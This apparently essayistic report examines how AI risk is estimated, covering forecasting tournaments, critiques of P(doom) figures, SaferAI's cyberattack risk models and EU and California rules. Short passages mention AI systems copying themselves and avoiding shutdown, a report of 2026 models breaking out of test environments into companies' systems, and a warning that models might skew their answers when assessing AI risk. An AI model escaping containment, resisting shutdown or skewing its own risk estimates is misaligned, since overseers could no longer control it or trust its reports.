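Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), two years before Hubinger's post. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for AI extinction.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

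A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the frequency of such impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No tested theory connects technical progress in AI, and governments' response to it, with the chance of extinction.

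Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could tell from a track record that a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

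That conclusion is too strong, because in their example F and G answer different questions, and luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. Write ε for G's minimum of 1%. F's average advantage per question is then about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4, so the number of questions needed is

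N ≈ 1.645² × 4 ÷ ε² ≈ 108,000.

A tester would need about 1,000 questions on which G's forecast is 1% and F's is lower. About five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. This test is feasible for ordinary rare events, but nobody has a thousand questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case that matters to them.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join the field. A forecaster who is unsure might also report the top of their range, because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone weighing expected losses also needs that average. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low because they think people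 who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof, which is a political principle and not evidence about the size of the risk.

After Hubinger's post, critics focused on the authority a number gains from the person who states it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) objects that when a head of alignment science says "10%", the public assumes the figure is based on expertise and data. He wants researchers to explain the dangers without giving a figure. But a warning of "serious risk" from the same person would have the same authority, and readers could take it to mean 1% or 50%.

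In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) points out that people usually hold forecasters to account by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting, which does not work if the event is everyone's death. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much, because it would not show what to regulate. He compares it to a mainframe manufacturer's detailed forecast of world demand for computing power, which did not consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops.

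### What a stated number allows

Defenders reply that a number at least shows how far apart two people are, though a single number does not show why. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He disputes an early step in the argument. Carlsmith's format would have revealed this disagreement, but Hubinger's post did not.

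People can also use numbers to check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a particular warning sign, such as an AI system escaping and copying itself, at 5%. To be consistent, their estimate of the risk after seeing the warning sign can be at most 0.1% ÷ 5%, or 2%. If they say they would then think extinction quite likely, at least one of these beliefs has to change.

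A policy can be checked in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. A reader commented below their essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either. Suppose a restriction costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1m. The restriction is worth its cost if

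p × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion ≥ $1 trillion, and therefore p ≥ 0.125%.

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% are both above this threshold, so on these assumptions the two groups would not need to settle their dispute. If the restriction increased the risk instead, no value of p could justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who want a pause is therefore partly about what a pause would do, and a better estimate of p would not resolve it.

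In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers tries to work out how much he should worry. He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would feel obliged to do if his estimate were high. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it. He also gives the argument that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

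This calculation is correct if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, that requires mathematicians to remove a hundredth of it. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, they would have to remove more than a quarter. Writing the sum down shows that the case for the institute depends on how much mathematicians can achieve, which is as hard to verify as the risk itself. Gowers stresses that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

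### Better and worse methods

Some ways of producing such estimates are better than others. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that gave probabilities for global catastrophes. About 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument, and these included every source on AI. Their informal ratings include the following:

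| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Average of a survey | medium | low | medium | low |
| Weighting people by past accuracy | low to medium | low | low | low |
| Training and structured discussion | medium to high | medium | low | medium |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |

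Hubinger's estimate belongs in the first row. Beard and colleagues note that such figures are popular because they are easy to produce and carry a well-known person's name, while researchers who admit uncertainty or show their reasoning risk looking less credible.

An explicit model does not guarantee a better answer. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Motivated inputs can also understate a danger. In one estimate of nuclear war, the author openly selected evidence so as not to appear "alarmist".

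Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods for AI in particular. They warned that superforecasters had been less successful at predicting events more than a year away, and that there was no obvious way to tell how short-run and long-run accuracy were related.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested both questions. According to a post co-written by Hadshar, it took participants through four stages of forecasting and deliberation and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading others. Correct forecasts of extinction can't be rewarded, so on long-run questions participants earned rewards for predicting each other's forecasts. This method has worked as well as ordinary scoring on some real questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but it could also reward people for guessing the fashionable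 answer.

The AI specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The institute reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider this forecasting exercise the best of its kind, read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the sort of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

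In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven were specialists concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or unrecoverable collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

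Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They had in effect chosen different reference classes, and eight weeks of evidence and argument gave neither side a decisive reason to switch.

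The two groups disagreed less when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A headline that sceptics put the risk at 0.12% would be accurate, but it would leave out their concern about these broader, longer-term risks.

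### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament questions that events had settled by mid-2025 included four measures of AI progress. On all four, the specialists had given higher probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
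| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

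The AI results are some evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better. They gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably caused all four, in which case the results favour the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

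Even strong evidence about the pace of AI would settle only part of an extinction estimate. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe,

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI).

In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance of AI that outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Their totals of 0.12% and 20% imply about 0.13% and 23% for the second factor. If everyone learned that powerful AI was certain, the totals would rise only to those figures. The sceptics should raise their estimate further if AI would also arrive earlier, because more of the century would remain for something to go wrong. Still, almost all of the gap between the groups lies in the second factor, and a good score on benchmark questions provides little evidence about that factor.

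Other short-run questions are more relevant. The sceptics said they would take demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, more seriously than theoretical arguments. Nolan reports that in 2026 models from several developers broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems, which is close to what the sceptics had in mind, though not the same. Yet participants expected the answer to one of their best questions for 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Although short-run results can discredit an extinction estimate that depends on slow progress, they cannot validate one that depends on what happens after AI surpasses people.

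### Forecasts since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about smaller disasters and about risks under stated conditions. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The estimate fell almost back to 0.3% if safeguards such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also in place.

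Both groups expected AI to acquire these abilities no earlier than 2030, but it already had some of them by the time the institute published. The 1.5%, like other small yearly chances, is harder to check than this condition was. The estimate is still useful for judging safeguards, because an increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But specialists who misjudged how soon AI would acquire these abilities may also have misjudged how much the abilities would help an attacker.

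The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered questions about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. This fivefold difference is substantial, but much smaller than the more than hundredfold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023.

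In September 2026 the institute launched an automated dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading language models. On 10 September it put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The panel's figures for 2050 and 2100 were 2% and 5%. The panel had answered before the summer's break-ins, so the models' forecasts drew on more recent news, but their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

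The Forecasting Research Institute defends the dashboard by noting that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. This shows skill on questions with known outcomes, but superforecasters' skill on such questions did not settle whose extinction estimates to trust. The models were presumably also trained on many published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with people, or with each other, is only weak evidence that their estimates are right.

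The dashboard's forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. The forecasts cover losses of increasing size, so together they form a rough loss exceedance curve. Readers have to check the definitions here too, because economic damage counts as well as deaths. An incident that causes $220bn of damage and kills nobody passes the same threshold as one that kills 100,000 people.

The expert panel estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100bn of damage by 2050, and superforecasters estimated 70%. Such events could eventually test the left-hand end of the curve but, as with the Reactor Safety Study, would provide much less evidence about the far right-hand end.

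## Nine simulated models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen often enough to provide the kind of evidence that forecasts of extinction lack. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published risk models of nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). The models estimate the yearly economic damage from each kind, both without AI and with attackers who have full use of it.

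### From an attempted attack to a yearly loss

The team described each scenario by its attacker, target and method, and graded attackers from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable states). There were too many possible combinations to model, so the team favoured realistic attacks that had often happened before, and included only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

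The expected yearly loss in each scenario is a product of four inputs:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1m. The expected annual loss is $100m. If AI raises the number of gangs by 30%, attempts per gang by 20%, the chance of success by half (to 3%) and the damage per success by 20%, the expected loss almost triples, to $281m, because these increases multiply.

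To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving between machines. It kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack and multiplied their chances of success. Five stages with a 46% chance each give a 2% chance overall. Raising each stage to 50% gives 3%, the increase of one half in the example.

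The team first estimated a baseline, the value of every input if AI gave attackers no real help. It used case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years. A specialist reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often hide successful attacks.

Next, the team linked the inputs to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each input, experts estimated its value if AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones, so one scenario with ten inputs required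 50 estimates from each expert.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and revised them. This took so much work that the team used experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

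A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing each input from that expert's range and multiplying the results. The output shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss. It does not show the chance that a year's losses will exceed a given amount, as a loss exceedance curve would. An average of $281m could mean 281 attacks a year costing $1m each, or one attack a century costing $28bn. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, and that experts find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate averages.

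### Seven rises and two falls

The team ran each risk model at two levels of AI ability. The first matched the best scores in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second assumed an AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

| Attacker level | Attack | Effect of 2025 AI on expected loss |
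|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | rise |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | rise |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | rise |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | rise |
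| 5 | Espionage against governments and defence firms | fall |

The rise in estimated risk in seven of the nine models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had left out attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference. The falls in the other two are more surprising. The simulated experts attributed them to 2025 AI tools misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down.

Part of the fall comes from arithmetic. For quantities such as the damage per attack, the simulation uses a distribution with the average

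(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline for a ransom runs from $1m to $30m, with $2m most likely and an average of $6.5m. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help attackers might raise the most likely value to $3m but give a range of only $1m to $8m. The average then falls to $3.5m, although the expert meant to predict an increase. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. They think this and the experts' doubts about AI tools together caused the falls.

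No single input drove the results. In the invented example, the higher chance of success accounts for 39% of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, extra gangs for 25%, and extra attempts and damage for 18% each. In SaferAI's results, the main contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. SaferAI also calculated Borgonovo's δ for each input and found that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Studying only one input, such as how often attacks succeed, would therefore not settle the estimates.

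Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but think they can help people set priorities. This overstates how useful the numbers are for comparing scenarios. As with the reactor study, a ranking is more reliable than a total only if the items share most of their errors, and the narrow ranges lowered the estimates for some scenarios much more than for others.

### Nine people and one language model

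Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, so if three quantities are each 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large. The human experts' final estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

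The human figure is not necessarily the better one. Its average lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a few very high values pulled it up. If eight experts expected AI to double the damage and one expected it to multiply the damage by 100, the average multiplier would be about 13. With only nine volunteers, a different group might have given a very different answer.

The team checked whether the experts who disagreed most with the group also gave the widest ranges, as someone aware of being an outlier might. It did this instead of scoring them on seed questions. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Murray and colleagues note that this check doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value with AI that was three times lower.

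The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, which was a mistake because the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' combined estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but their opinions were not independent because one language model played all five.

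Using AI to estimate the risk from AI creates a further problem, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score defined the 2025 level of ability, and the same model estimated how much damage that ability would do. If it misjudged what AI systems can do, it would make the same mistake throughout the eight scenarios. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable systems might notice that they are helping to assess AI and skew their answers. SaferAI's results don't show that this happened, and the narrow ranges already explain part of the low estimates. But a low estimate from a system with a possible stake in the answer needs an independent check, just as a bank's estimate of its own risk does.

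### Benchmark scores as stand-ins for danger

The phishing scenario had the largest rise, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. A language model can write a convincing email even if it cannot solve any hacking puzzles. The baseline assumes that any AI available to attackers could not solve even the easiest of the chosen tasks, but such a system might already have been useful for fraud. In that case, the baseline already includes part of AI's effect, and the estimated rise is too small.

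The scores also stop rising once an AI system can solve the hardest task, so a much stronger system gets the same estimated risk. AI developers have released much stronger systems since October 2025, so the results for that month are outdated. For instance, before the break-ins of summer 2026, the simulated experts in the scenario about large infrastructure said that AI could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated attacks. The results for an AI system that can solve every task are probably a better guide to the present, but the risk models don't cover any system beyond that level.

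The simulation also treats some linked things as separate. Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages is sound if each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages succeeding. SaferAI asked its experts to assume only that the previous stage had succeeded. The two conditions are equivalent when an attacker must complete the stages in order, but the tactics in MITRE's catalogue can occur in any order and more than once.

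As with Carlsmith's six steps, one belief about AI can affect several inputs. SaferAI's simulation takes all its inputs from one expert at a time, which preserves differences between optimists and pessimists, but it draws each input separately within that expert's ranges. If an expert thinks AI is equally likely to double all four inputs or leave all four unchanged, the expected loss is (1 + 16) ÷ 2, or 8.5 times the baseline, but separate draws give only 1.5⁴, or 5.1 times. Asking experts how each pair of inputs is related would be laborious, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to build smaller models, and warn that estimating these relationships badly could add more uncertainty than it removes.

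### Attacks that nobody has described

Adding up the nine scenarios does not give the total risk from cyberattacks. The method also cannot express some new dangers as a multiple of a baseline. If hobbyists have never sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero even if AI makes such an attack possible. Someone would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts without past attacks to work from.

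At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants suggested that many current AI risk models give a lower bound on risk because they leave out so many scenarios. This is true only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. If the human experts overestimated the damage from ransomware tenfold, the sum over nine scenarios could exceed the true total even with important attacks missing.

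*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to fill the gaps. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, insurers already receive detailed accounts of invented attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and have to estimate their losses. The paper calls for an institution to do this repeatedly for AI. One group would write a detailed catastrophe, and insurance underwriters would estimate its yearly frequency and cost. After each round, the institution would publish the story with an updated estimate of the total risk.

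They calculate what an analyst who considers only past events would miss. If π is the chance that this analyst would think of a scenario anyway, λ its yearly frequency and ξ its average cost, the average error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

A $10bn catastrophe expected once a century causes an expected loss of $100m a year. If the analyst has a 25% chance of thinking of it, the estimate is on average $75m a year too low.

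However, this formula measures the error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on an imagined loss. They allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate vivid stories, every round makes the total worse. The main protection is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, so that nobody decides how likely their own invented catastrophe is. This should reduce motivated inputs, though the underwriters may have commercial reasons to prefer a high or low figure.

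Kaplan and Garrick wanted to assign a frequency to a category called "other". Carpenter and colleagues would shrink that category by describing what is in it, which at least gives defenders something to prepare for. Their procedure cannot measure what remains, and they warn that after working through many scenarios, analysts may become too confident that they have covered everything.

### Attackers who respond to the estimate

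Unlike pumps and earthquakes, attackers can read a risk assessment and adapt to it. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, as the reactor study had, and asked specialists how likely terrorists were to make each choice. In 2008 the National Research Council concluded that treating these choices as random events was a fundamental mistake. An intelligent enemy watches the country's defences and looks for weaknesses, so the probability of an attack should be an output of the analysis, not an input. The council also found mathematical errors and recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults.

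Cox, whose work on risk matrices made a similar case against rankings, developed this objection with Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a terrorist who avoids the attacks that officials rank as most likely, expecting strong defences, and the ones they rank as least likely, expecting failure. The terrorist picks the attack in the middle, so any ranking the officials produce will be wrong. Another terrorist might trust the officials' judgement and choose whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

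Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if successful. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using a conventional analysis expects attack B and puts all the protection there. But the attacker might be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't.

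| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing | Expected deaths if the attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, even if the defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are perfectly calibrated. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad expected result across the plausible cases, which here means protecting against both.

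They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because the attacker will sometimes give up. But in their own figures, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because every attack now succeeds, even though the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%.

Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine this record of attacks by elite and ordinary terrorists:

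| Attackers | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups, but it looks weaker in the last row because mostly ordinary attackers have used it. A defender who sees only that row will wrongly conclude that A is the greater danger. SaferAI's baselines also come partly from past attacks, so they depend on who used each method. If AI lets ordinary criminals work like skilled ones, or leads skilled ones to change methods, the old success rates may be a poor starting point.

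A defender of the government's method objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. Brown and Cox would spend less effort on guessing the next target and more on making power grids and other systems able to survive many kinds of attack.

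Their objection applies fully to SaferAI's espionage scenario, where a few states choose their targets carefully. It is weaker for phishing or ransomware, because thousands of criminals together may behave more predictably than any one of them. But SaferAI still models each of these scenarios separately and leaves out new defences. If better backups halved the success rate of ransomware in the invented example, the calculated loss would fall from $281m to $140m. The real saving would be smaller if some gangs switched to stealing data, as the Cl0p ransomware group increasingly has.

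### Testing the models against events

Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes without observing the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. In September 2026, they reported two partial checks suggested at their workshop. Analysts can test whether the most important inputs keep the same ranking when different experts supply the estimates. This reveals fragile models, but not models that are wrong in the same way every time. Researchers can also run uplift experiments and compare the results with the experts' estimates for particular stages of an attack. Such experiments could show how much AI helps a novice break into a network, but not how many more novices will try. Murray and colleagues add that nobody can run a realistic uplift experiment on a leading state's hackers.

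In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also argue that several imperfect models may be better than one. They regard it as a good sign if two models give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of the available safeguards. They argue that this can happen but do not show that it has. Murray and other SaferAI researchers helped write the paper, so it is not an independent assessment of their method.

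If the two models agreed on the order, that would help someone choose among safeguards, as it would help Stark's building owner, but it would not help them decide whether any safeguard is worth its cost. The agreement would also be little evidence that the order is right if both models used the same benchmarks or the same language model.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, which might seem to offer a direct test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses do not change, its makers should review it. A rise in attacks is harder to interpret. SaferAI's models compare a world in which every attacker uses AI with one in which AI helps nobody, and neither describes 2025 or 2026. If a share s of criminal activity uses AI, and AI multiplies the damage from that activity by U, then total damage relative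 to the baseline is

1 + s × (U − 1).

Suppose damage doubled in a year. If U is 3, the share of attackers using AI could have grown from 10% to 70%. If U is 10, growth from 10% to 31% would be enough. Without knowing what share of attackers used AI in each year, nobody could tell which value of U was right. The gap between these two values is smaller than the largest gap between the estimates of SaferAI's human and simulated experts.

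A count of attacks also leaves out the damage per attack, and the count can rise because victims or investigators get better at recognising AI's involvement. Better defences could hide a real effect of AI. Jackson and colleagues expect the comparison to get harder, because as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, few attacks without it will remain to serve as a baseline. The autumn's reports therefore support the direction of most of SaferAI's estimates but cannot confirm the size of any.

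A prediction recorded in advance would be a better test. Suppose an insurer of 100,000 small companies normally receives 200 ransomware claims a year. If the claims were independent, chance would move that number by about 14 in a typical year, so a doubling would be easy to detect. SaferAI could predict the number and cost of next year's claims from the human and the simulated experts' estimates, while investigators recorded how often the attackers had used AI. The models would also have to do better than a forecast of no change. Brown and Cox cite a US system for predicting political crises that could have nearly met its accuracy targets by assuming that current conditions would continue, even though it would then have missed every new conflict.

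Such a test could show within a year or two whether the ransomware estimates were badly wrong. It would reveal much less about rarer attacks, such as sabotage of a large power station.

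## What rules and company policies ask of AI risk estimates

No law requires AI developers to simulate risks as SaferAI did. The closest thing to a requirement to estimate them is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

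### The European code and California's law

Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The examples given are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" by "impact: high", and a numerical entry in the form "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage".

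A developer can therefore estimate a probability by writing "unlikely", a word that readers interpret very differently. Numerical estimates can also be very coarse. An entry that gives a 1–10% probability of losing €1bn–€10bn covers expected losses from €10m to €1bn. A coloured risk matrix is enough for now, but developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, so regulators could come to expect simulations if those improve.

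The decision to release a model depends mainly on tiers of risk, which developers define under Measure 4.1 by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates if they wish. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, by criteria they write and justify themselves. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, though almost no such record exists for catastrophes.

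The code does require one estimate that can later be checked against what happens. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain their assumptions. Regulators could score these forecasts much as Cooke scores experts on seed questions, although the code does not provide for it. A good score would show that a company can predict its own progress, but not that it can predict the resulting harm.

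California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for the size of a loss, the horizontal axis of a loss exceedance curve, but no limit on the probability of exceeding them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but they choose the method.

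SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both a billion-dollar cyberattack and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered disasters near the lower end of that range about thirty times likelier than one that killed more than a tenth of humanity. A rating of "low catastrophic risk" therefore means little unless the reader knows which event it describes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both sets of rules, uses "systemic" for the risks covered by either. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents.

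### What the companies' judgements rest on

Company policies came before these laws and influenced them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, listed levels of AI ability and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

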